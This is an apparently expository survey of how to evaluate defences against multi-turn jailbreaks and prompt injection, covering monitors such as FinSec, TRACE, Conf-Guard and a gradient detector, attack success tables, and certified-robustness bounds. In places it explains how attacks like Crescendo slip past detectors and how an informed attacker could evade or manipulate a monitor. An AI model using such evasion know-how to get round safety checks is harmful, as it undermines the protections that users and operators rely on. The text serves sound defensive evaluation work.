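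Evaluators should also measure how many user tasks the agent completes while it is under attack. In the human competition that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo, an attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, while their automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's goal. The stricter rule makes sense for attackers who want to avoid notice, but it leaves out attacks that disrupt the user's work. If 5 of 100 attacks succeed, the agent may have finished the user's task in the other 95 cases or abandoned it. If it abandoned all 95, anyone who can email the agent can stop it from working.

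## Testing defences that read the whole conversation

A monitor that checks one message at a time misses a theft split into several payments, so developers also build defences that read the whole conversation. Each defence needs a rule for combining many weak signs of an attack into a single decision about whether to block.

The simplest rule is to average the risk over the turns, but *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) shows why this fails. If every message has a risk score of 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 whether there is one message or twenty, even if later messages carry more weight. A monitor that blocks at 0.7 would never block the conversation.

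*SafeDream* (2026) adds up the evidence instead. It converts the risk $r_t$ at each turn to log-odds, subtracts the average $\kappa$ for harmless conversations, and keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$G_t=\max\Big(0,\;G_{t-1}+\log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}-\kappa\Big)$$

Suppose $\kappa$ is −2 and every message has a risk of 0.3, which is −0.85 in log-odds. Each message adds 1.15, so the total passes an alarm level of 4 at the fourth message. While the total is high but below the alarm level, SafeDream generates possible continuations of the conversation to see whether they lead to harm.

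### Simulating attacks inside a defence

Evaluators normally measure a defence by attacking it and counting the failures. A defence can also simulate attacks while it runs, to estimate how dangerous a real conversation might become. Those simulations are part of the defence, so evaluators still have to attack the whole system to find out whether it works.

FinSec, a monitor for financial agents, relies on simulated attacks. Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Conversations Risk Detection LLMs in Financial Agents via Multi-Stage Generative Rollout*, note that adversarial analysis usually serves to assess robustness, and describe adapting it to build high-risk scenarios inside a monitor. FinSec scores a conversation in four steps:

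1. **Suspicious patterns.** It searches recent messages for six patterns based on anti-money-laundering practice, such as splitting a payment into smaller ones or moving money in a circle. Each pattern's score combines keywords, similarity of meaning and the order of events.
2. **Simulated continuations.** It combines the pattern score with the user's profile and history to estimate future risk. If the estimate is high enough, FinSec simulates several ways the conversation could continue. Each continuation's score is the highest risk at any of its turns, and FinSec averages these scores. It then uses the average or its earlier estimate, whichever is higher.
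3. **A language-model verdict.** A language model reads the conversation along with a few labelled examples, writes an analysis and answers "safe" or "unsafe". FinSec converts the answer to a number.
4. **A weighted sum.** FinSec adds up the three scores, each multiplied by a weight, and blocks the conversation if the total exceeds a threshold.

The average in the second step can hide the worst outcome. Suppose FinSec simulates four continuations and scores them 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The average is only 0.3, but an attacker chooses what to say next and can steer towards the continuation that scored 0.9, so the highest score is a better guide to the risk. The paper is inconsistent about which to use. Its main formula takes the average, while a separate algorithm takes the maximum, which the paper describes as a worst-case estimate.

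Taking the maximum would cause more false alarms. If each simulated continuation of a harmless conversation has an independent 5% chance of a falsely high score, ten continuations have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

The weights can hide a warning too. By default, the language model's verdict has a weight of 0.75, and the other two scores have weights between 0.10 and 0.15. Jiang and Wu kept these low to limit false alarms. Suppose the weights are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75, and the scores are 0.2 for patterns, 0.9 for simulated continuations and 0.1 for the verdict:

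$$0.10(0.2)+0.15(0.9)+0.75(0.1)=0.02+0.135+0.075=0.23$$

The simulations produced a strong warning, but the total is still low because, with these weights, the patterns and simulations together can add at most 0.25.

FinSec switches to a second set of weights if the simulated scenarios contain an injection or the language model outputs "unsafe". In this example the model outputs "safe", so only a simulated injection would trigger the switch, and a thief who splits payments doesn't need an injection. The paper gives no values for the second set, so we can't calculate how much the switch would change the total.

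### FinSec's results

Jiang and Wu tested FinSec on the finance records in *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024). Of these 126 records, 39 are unsafe and 87 are safe. They average 2.34 turns, where a turn is an action by the agent and the result it gets back, not a message from the user. Yuan and colleagues left out jailbreaks because they assume that the user means no harm. The records cover prompt injections and the agent's own mistakes, but not a user who works towards fraud over several messages, which is the case Jiang and Wu designed the simulations to anticipate.

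The main result is an *F1 score*, which penalises both misses and false alarms:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct flags}}{2\times\text{correct flags}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}}$$

FinSec scored 90.13%, the average of 94.55% on injections and 85.71% on unintended risks. OpenAI's o3 model scored 76.48% with R-Judge's standard prompt.

Jiang and Wu also report an "attack success rate" of 9.09%. They calculate it as one minus a weighted detection rate on the recorded dialogues, so it is a miss rate. No attacker read FinSec's decisions or reworded a message after a block, so the figure can't be compared with the success rate of a live attack.

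The published percentages suggest that this figure is based on very few cases. They fit a test with 37 unsafe records, perhaps because two of the 39 served as examples in the prompt. FinSec would then have caught all 26 injections, with three false alarms, and 9 of the 11 unintended risks, with one false alarm. The miss rates would be 0% and 18.2%, which average 9.09%. If this reconstruction is right, the whole "attack success rate" comes from two missed records that contained no attack. Two misses in 11 are compatible with a true miss rate for unintended risks of about 5% to 48%.

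Before building FinSec, Jiang and Wu tried putting adversarial instructions directly into the language model's prompt. Overall F1 was 82.85% with the instructions and 83.27% without them. They think the instructions made the model too defensive. Financial conversations are full of amounts, accounts and permissions, so a model looking for attacks may flag ordinary transactions. The paper's two results tables report different scores without the instructions, so the size of any effect is uncertain.

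Jiang and Wu then moved the adversarial analysis into a separate step. FinSec did better than both prompts, but it also added the pattern search and the weighted sum, so the comparison doesn't show how much the simulated attacks contributed.

### TRACE and seven live attacks

Miah and colleagues tested their defence, TRACE, by attacking it. TRACE is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to assess the conversation before each reply, without showing the user the assessment. It looks for 11 signs of manipulation, such as claims of authority or a task split into harmless-looking parts. It then generates arguments for an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intentions, scores both, and decides whether to answer fully, answer only in general terms or decline.

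The training data included 4,000 attack conversations from five methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 sensitive but harmless ones. For the test, the researchers ran seven attack methods on 120 harmful goals. They had kept all of these goals out of training, along with two of the methods, FITD and AMA (which uses analogies). The table gives attack success rates against three defences, TRACE, NBF and STAIR. NBF is a filter that compares each conversation with a learned boundary between safe and unsafe, and STAIR is a model trained to reason about safety before it answers.

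| Attack | In TRACE's training | No defence | NBF | STAIR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTeaming | Yes | 90.8% | 85.8% | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| Crescendo | Yes | 74.2% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| ActorAttack | Yes | 45.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Chain of Attack | Yes | 98.3% | 87.4% | 42.5% | 21.7% |
| ICON | Yes | 86.7% | 7.5% | 69.2% | 1.7% |
| FITD | No | 80.8% | 74.2% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| AMA | No | 48.3% | 31.7% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
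| Average | | 74.9% | 50.6% | 31.4% | 14.5% |

NBF's results depend heavily on the attack. It stopped most ICON attacks but had little effect on Chain of Attack.

TRACE protects less well against attacks it was not trained on. Compared with the undefended model, it cut the average success rate by 84% for the five attacks used in training and by 70% for the two held-out ones. Its lead over STAIR on AMA is only one goal out of 120. FITD was not entirely new to the defence, because Miah and colleagues cite it as a basis for one of their 11 signs.

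The attacker's effort per successful jailbreak rose by a factor ranging from 3.1 for AMA to 122 for ICON. Most of ICON's increase came from its success rate, which fell by a factor of about 51, while its average effort per goal only slightly more than doubled.

None of the seven methods specifically targets TRACE. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew its design could word messages to avoid the 11 signs, or use prompt injection to manipulate the hidden assessment. The 14.5% figure therefore applies to attackers who adapt to the replies but know nothing about the defence.

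### Robust Critics and simulated users

Belaire and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and add *critics*, small scoring models trained to predict how well a conversation will turn out. At each turn, the language model generates five guesses about what the user wants. A critic scores them, and the system picks one at random, with higher-scoring guesses more likely to be picked. The language model then generates several replies based on that guess, and another critic scores those to guide the final choice.

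The test simulates users by giving a language model a request from an existing collection and instructing it to start with innocent questions and build up to the request gradually. The table shows the results when critics based on a smaller model guided GPT-5.4-mini.

| Test | Attacks resisted, without critics | With critics | Harmless goals completed, without critics | With critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
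| Medical questions | 45.9% | 75.5% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| General requests | 48.3% | 71.3% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

The critics helped a lot and had little effect on harmless users, but between 25% and 30% of the attacks still succeeded. The results may also somewhat overstate how well the critics work. The simulator scores replies by the same rules that rewarded the critics in training, so the critics may have learned to exploit its scoring errors. The attackers also follow one general plan of gradual escalation and have no information about the critics.

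The strongest part of this design is its test of over-refusal. The simulated harmless users also build up gradually to their requests, some of which sound alarming, so their conversations look much like the attacks. Miah and colleagues instead used two sets of single prompts, 2,327 in total, that seem harmful but are not. TRACE fully answered about 93% of them, as did the undefended model, while STAIR fully answered only 44% of one set and 62% of the other. STAIR's low attack success rates therefore partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. TRACE avoids that problem on single prompts, but a long, harmless conversation about a sensitive subject would contain more that it could mistake for an attack.

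### Synthetic and real harmless conversations

A defence can look usable or unusable depending on which harmless conversations it is tested on. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector that reads the target model's gradients. It pairs the user's text with a compliant opening, "Sure", and calculates the direction in which training on that reply would change certain weights. The detector treats the text as more suspicious the closer this direction is to the average for known harmful requests.

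The method was designed for single prompts. To apply it to conversations, the researchers scored every run of one or more consecutive user messages and took the highest score. They also tried scoring all the user's messages together. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

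| Attacks | Harmless conversations | Target model | One message | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 537 written by people | 183 synthetic | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 537 written by people | 2,000 real | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 149 successful Crescendo attacks | 2,000 real | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 537 written by people | 2,000 real | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

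The synthetic conversations were short, polished exchanges about subjects such as cooking and travel. With its threshold set using these conversations, the three-message version wrongly flagged 8.7% of them and flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Not every flag on a real conversation was a mistake, because Sheta and colleagues deliberately kept some that contained jailbreak text. An operator who relied on the synthetic test would still have blocked nearly all conversations with real users.

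Reading more of the conversation made the detector worse on Llama, probably because harmless messages diluted the signal from the harmful one. On Qwen, scoring all the messages together worked best but was only slightly better than chance. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a setting chosen for one model suits another.

The detector scored Crescendo attackers' messages as less suspicious than those of ordinary users, even though Crescendo was not designed to evade it. Crescendo's questions are calm and formal, and the harmful text appears in the target's replies, which the detector doesn't read. Sheta and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to lower the gradient score, so they make no claim about robustness to such an attacker.

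A fair comparison between monitors fixes the rate of false alarms. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, set each monitor's threshold so that it blocked 5% of harmless conversations, then measured how many attacks got through. On conversations generated by GPT models, 5.8% of attacks got past WildGuard, an existing safety classifier, and 3.8% got past their own monitor. With attack messages written by people and real harmless conversations, 34.9% got past WildGuard and 19.8% got past their monitor. When they set thresholds using some attack strategies and tested on others, their monitor sometimes missed its target for blocked attacks.

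### The test a defence should face

The four defences tested above each lack at least one part of a complete test.

| Defence | Attacker | New kinds of attack | Attacker who knows the defence | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinSec | None, only recorded dialogues | No | No | 87 recorded dialogues |
| TRACE | Seven live methods | Two methods | No | 2,327 single prompts |
| Robust Critics | Simulated users | New requests, same general plan | No | Simulated conversations |
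| Gradient detector | None, only recorded attacks | Yes, as it was built from single prompts | No | 2,000 real conversations |

None of the tests included an attacker who knew the defence, even though adaptive attacks have broken many defences that withstood standard attacks. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that its detector beat Claude Opus 4.7 on unfamiliar data, but it also leaves robustness to adaptive attacks for future work.

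For a monitor on the bank's assistant, a complete test would have these parts:

- **Unseen attacks.** The evaluator keeps at least two attack methods out of the design, the training and the choice of threshold, and picks ones that differ from the rest. Their success rates appear separately, next to the rates without the monitor.
- **An informed attacker.** The attacker receives a description of the monitor, sees when it blocks a conversation and can try again within the agreed budget. It attacks the complete system. Against FinSec, it would probably concentrate on the language model's verdict, which carries three quarters of the default weight.
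- **Harmless conversations.** These come from real customers where possible and match the attacks in length. They include difficult cases, such as someone who pays four builders in one day or asks how a fraud works after losing money to one. The evaluator sets the threshold on some of them and measures false alarms on the others.
- **Timing.** A block counts only if it comes before the harm, which for the bank means before the third transfer. Labelling finished dialogues, as in FinSec's test, can't show this.

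The acceptable rate of false alarms, like the acceptable loss of an agent's work, depends on how rare attacks are. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor that stops 80% of attacks and blocks 5% of harmless conversations will block about 62 harmless ones for every attack it stops. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% would reduce that to about six if the monitor still stopped 80% of attacks, but raising the threshold to reach that rate would probably let more attacks through.

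## Proving a minimum level of safety

A *certificate* is a proved lower bound on a model's safety against every attack in a defined set, such as the set RobustBench uses for a CIFAR-10 model. A failed attack doesn't provide this guarantee, because a better attack might succeed. Such a set is much harder to define for conversations, because it must be narrow enough to prove something about and still include what real attackers do.

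### Randomized smoothing

For a small network, a program can determine exactly whether any allowed change alters the label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values. Their method, *randomized smoothing*, works for a network of any size because it doesn't analyse the network's internals. It runs the classifier on many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label.

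Suppose the classifier labels noisy copies of a picture "cat" with probability $p_A$, which is above one half. An attacker changes the picture by $\delta$, which has an $L_2$ size of $\|\delta\|$. To find how far the probability of "cat" can fall, Cohen and colleagues consider the worst classifier consistent with $p_A$. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$, with "cat" on the original picture's side and another label on the other.

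Along the direction of the change, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. For a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies to fall on the near side, the boundary has to be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from the picture. The attacker's change moves the picture towards the boundary, so the probability of "cat" becomes

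$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that $\|\delta\|$ must be smaller than the *certified radius*

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

With noise of 0.25 and a top-class probability of at least 0.99, the radius is $0.25\times 2.33\approx 0.58$. A change of size 0.4 can lower the probability of "cat" to 77% at worst, and a change of 0.58 can lower it to 50%, so no attack within the radius can change the majority label.

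The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so a developer who certifies the vote but then deploys the original classifier without the noise has no guarantee.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. The sample size also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the data establish only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, so with noise of 0.25 the radius can't exceed about 0.95.

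On ImageNet, the method certified 49% of pictures as correctly classified at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. Certifying larger changes requires more noise, which hides more of the picture. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12% and clean accuracy 44%.

### Certificates for single prompts

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced *erase-and-check*, which protects against text added to a harmful request. Suppose a request has 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an attacker appends 20 more to get it past a safety filter. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then deletes up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each deletion. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. The last version is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request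 as harmful, the prompt is blocked whatever 20 tokens the attacker added.

The filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests is therefore a lower bound on its accuracy under attack. On AdvBench requests, this accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task. With up to 20 deletions, the Llama 2 version allowed 97% of safe prompts and the classifier version allowed 98%.

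The number of versions the filter must check rises quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a 30-token prompt with up to three inserted tokens, it is 4,526.

*SmoothLLM* (2023) is closer to randomized smoothing. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy, and follows the majority of the model's responses. If each altered copy has an 80% chance of failing as a jailbreak, at least half of ten copies will fail 99.4% of the time. If the chance is 20%, this happens 3.3% of the time, so the vote helps only against attacks that small changes usually break.

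To calculate that chance, *SmoothLLM* assumes that the attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of its added text have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds, because attack success rates decline gradually as more characters change. This second paper instead assumes that attacks fail with at least a stated probability after $k$ changes, and derives a new bound from measured success rates.

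Other researchers have improved the calculations or the noise. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) turns the search for the worst possible model into a knapsack problem, the standard problem of choosing items under a weight limit. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), Cheng, Yang and colleagues delete random tokens instead of changing characters, and certify safety against changes to a limited number of tokens. On Llama 3, their method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a general theoretical analysis of smoothing defences.

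A fluent jailbreak may have no added text to delete and no fragile string to disturb. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 such prompts, including role-play and hypothetical scenarios, on six open-weight models. On average, 13.3% succeeded without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. The success rate was the same whether erase-and-check deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. In each of the 1,800 records, its safety filter classified every shortened version of the prompt the same way, so deleting text never exposed a hidden request.

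These results do not contradict the proofs, because the prompts do not meet the proofs' conditions. The small differences between the averages are less informative. Without a defence, four of the six models refused every prompt, but one of those four had an attack success rate of 11% with erase-and-check. A defence that can only block prompts should not cause such a rise, so variation between runs or in the scoring probably affected the comparison.

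### The bound for a whole conversation

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) includes multi-turn certificates against an attacker who tampers with the training data. Liu and colleagues, whose definition of multi-turn robustness appeared earlier, instead try to certify safety against the person writing the messages.

They represent the conversation so far as a *state*, a list of numbers that summarises its text. Let $p$ be the lowest probability that the next state is safe, taken over every safe state and every message the attacker may send. In terms of the hazard, $1-p$ is the highest risk of a first failure that the attacker can create at any turn. Each turn that starts safe then stays safe with probability at least $p$, so the worst-case probability of staying safe for $k$ turns satisfies

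$$\rho_k\ge p^k$$

With $p=0.95$, the guarantee is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. An operator who wants a guarantee of at least 0.90 can allow at most two turns.

The bound is often pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can return to the weakest state at every turn. But Liu and colleagues prove that no better bound holds for every system. In their counterexample, each turn is safe with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before, so $\rho_k$ is exactly $p^k$. Improving the bound therefore requires an additional assumption about how conversations develop, and Liu and colleagues propose two.

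### Safety persistence

The first assumption concerns the *safety margin*, the distance from the current state to the nearest unsafe one. A system has *safety persistence* if, from every safe state and against every allowed attacker, there is a probability of at least $\beta$ that the next state is safe and keeps at least a fixed share of the margin. Liu and colleagues prove that $\rho_k\ge\beta^k$, and present this as an improvement when $\beta>p$.

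Under their definitions, $\beta$ can never be greater than $p$. If a turn stays safe and keeps its margin with probability at least $\beta$ from every safe state, then it stays safe with at least that probability. The persistence bound is valid, but because $p^k\ge\beta^k$, it is never tighter than the simple one.

In the paper's example, $\beta=0.98$ guarantees at least 90% safety for five turns, while $p=0.9$ guarantees it for only one. But if $\beta$ is 0.98, $p$ is at least 0.98, and the simple bound gives the same five-turn guarantee. The apparent gain comes entirely from underestimating $p$. An evaluator who had proved $\beta=0.98$ could use 0.98 as the estimate of $p$ and would not need the margin.

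### Conversation modes

The second assumption divides the possible states into *modes*, regions of similar conversations. Each turn either stays in a mode or moves to another. In the paper's example, a 20-turn conversation moves three times. The 17 turns within a mode are each safe with probability 0.98 and the three moves with probability 0.7, so the bound is

$$0.98^{17}\times 0.7^3\approx 0.24$$

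Liu and colleagues compare this with $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$ and conclude that modes double the guarantee.

The definitions in the paper's Appendix B do not allow this combination of numbers. A move starts from a safe state with an allowed message, and $p$ is the lowest safety probability over all such cases. If a move can have a safety probability of 0.7, $p$ is at most 0.7, not 0.9.

The figure of 0.98 is also hard to reconcile with $p=0.9$. If it applied to every allowed message in every mode, every turn would be at least 98% safe, so $p$ would be at least 0.98 and the simple bound at least $0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$, far better than 0.24. The figure can be higher than $p$ only because the definition of safety within a mode covers only a restricted list of "admissible" messages, which must exclude the more dangerous ones.

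Unlike persistence, modes could still produce a real improvement. Suppose $p$ is 0.7, every message outside the lists reliably moves the conversation to another mode, and no attacker can cause more than three moves. The bound of 0.24 is then valid, while $0.7^{20}$ is only 0.0008. The bound improves because the attacker can reach the weak point only a limited number of times, not because the estimate of $p$ was loose.

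But Liu and colleagues assume the limit of three moves without proving it. If the attacker can change the subject at every turn, the modes bound also falls to $0.7^{20}$. A proof needs a limit that holds whatever the attacker says. For example, if adding a payee were the only especially risky step, the bank's software could allow it only once per conversation.

### What the experiments establish

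Liu and colleagues calculated their bounds for six models, all from 2024 or earlier. They used 150 AdvBench requests and let the attacker change up to five characters per message. They also ran 100 conversations per setting with each of two attacks, one that made random character changes and one that escalated through pre-written messages in the style of Crescendo. The table gives some of the results.

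| Model | Turns | Simple bound | Reported certified bound | Stayed safe, random changes | Stayed safe, escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 20% | 32% | 73% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 42% | 51% | 85% | 74% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 29% | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 1% | 2% | 30% | 22% |

The reported bounds are not certificates, because the researchers estimated the inputs to those bounds by averaging over random samples. To estimate safety within a mode, for example, they counted the safe responses to 100 randomly altered prompts, but the definition requires the *lowest* probability of a safe response over all allowed messages. If one misspelling in 100 always worked and the others never did, the average would be 99%, but an attacker who found that misspelling would always succeed. Random sampling is enough in randomized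 smoothing because the random noise is part of the system that Cohen and colleagues certify, whereas here the attacker chooses the changes.

The numbers also conflict with the theory. For Llama 2 over five turns, the paper reports 31% from persistence, 34% from modes and 36% from a formula that combines them. The combined formula equals the modes bound multiplied by $\beta$ once for each move, so it can't exceed 34%. The paper also gives $p=0.78$ and $\beta=0.79$ for this model, although $p$ can't be smaller than $\beta$. This difference of 0.01 could easily be sampling error. The 34% is equivalent to 0.81 per turn instead of 0.78, which is also a small difference for estimates based on 100 samples per mode.

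Liu and colleagues point out that measured safety was above the certified bound in every setting. This is weak support for the bound, because neither attack adapted to the model's replies and a stronger attacker might push safety below it. The default judge was also only a keyword rule, and the five-turn bound for Llama 2 fell from 36% to 33% when a trained classifier replaced it.

The guarantee does not cover rewording, so the results for the escalating attack can't confirm or refute it. The five-character limit is so tight that one of the paper's own examples of an allowed change, deleting the eight-letter word "detailed", exceeds it.

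### Guarantees for attackers of a known kind

Some researchers offer guarantees that cover reworded attacks but don't hold for every attack. *Conf-Guard*, the monitor by Zhang and colleagues, guarantees that it will stop a chosen share of attacks in time if new attacks come from the same source as a set of recorded ones. With 99 recorded attacks and a target of 95%, it sets the threshold so that it stops at least 95 of them before any unsafe reply reaches the user. A new attack from the same source is equally likely to have any rank when all 100 are ordered by how hard they are to stop, so it has at most a 5% chance of being among the five hardest.

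This reasoning works for any scoring method and any number of recorded attacks, but a small set limits how high a useful target can be. With 15 attacks, the highest is 15/16, or about 94%. To guarantee 95%, the monitor would have to block every conversation. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. It is also an average over possible sets of recorded attacks, so the threshold from a particular set may fall short of the target.

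An attacker from the same source may adapt to the model's replies during a conversation. For example, a developer could hire testers at random from a fixed pool, record their attacks, and expect the guarantee to hold for another tester from that pool. The guarantee would not cover someone who studied the finished monitor and designed an attack against it, because none of the recorded attackers had done so.

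Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, instead define a probability distribution over conversations. They link questions with similar meanings in a network and draw sequences of questions from it. In one version, the next question tends to move closer to a harmful goal if the model answers and further away if it refuses. A judge labels the replies, and the researchers calculate a confidence interval for the probability that a random conversation produces a catastrophic reply. For the worst model they tested, the lower end of the interval reached 70%.

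They chose this approach because they expect every model to fail in some conversation, so a worst-case test would not distinguish between models. Their intervals are useful for comparing models on the same distribution, but even when the average risk is low, many attacks can succeed, and an attacker has to find only one. For example, one hundred questions can form 10 billion sequences of five. If all were equally likely and only 1% led to a catastrophic reply, 100 million sequences would work.
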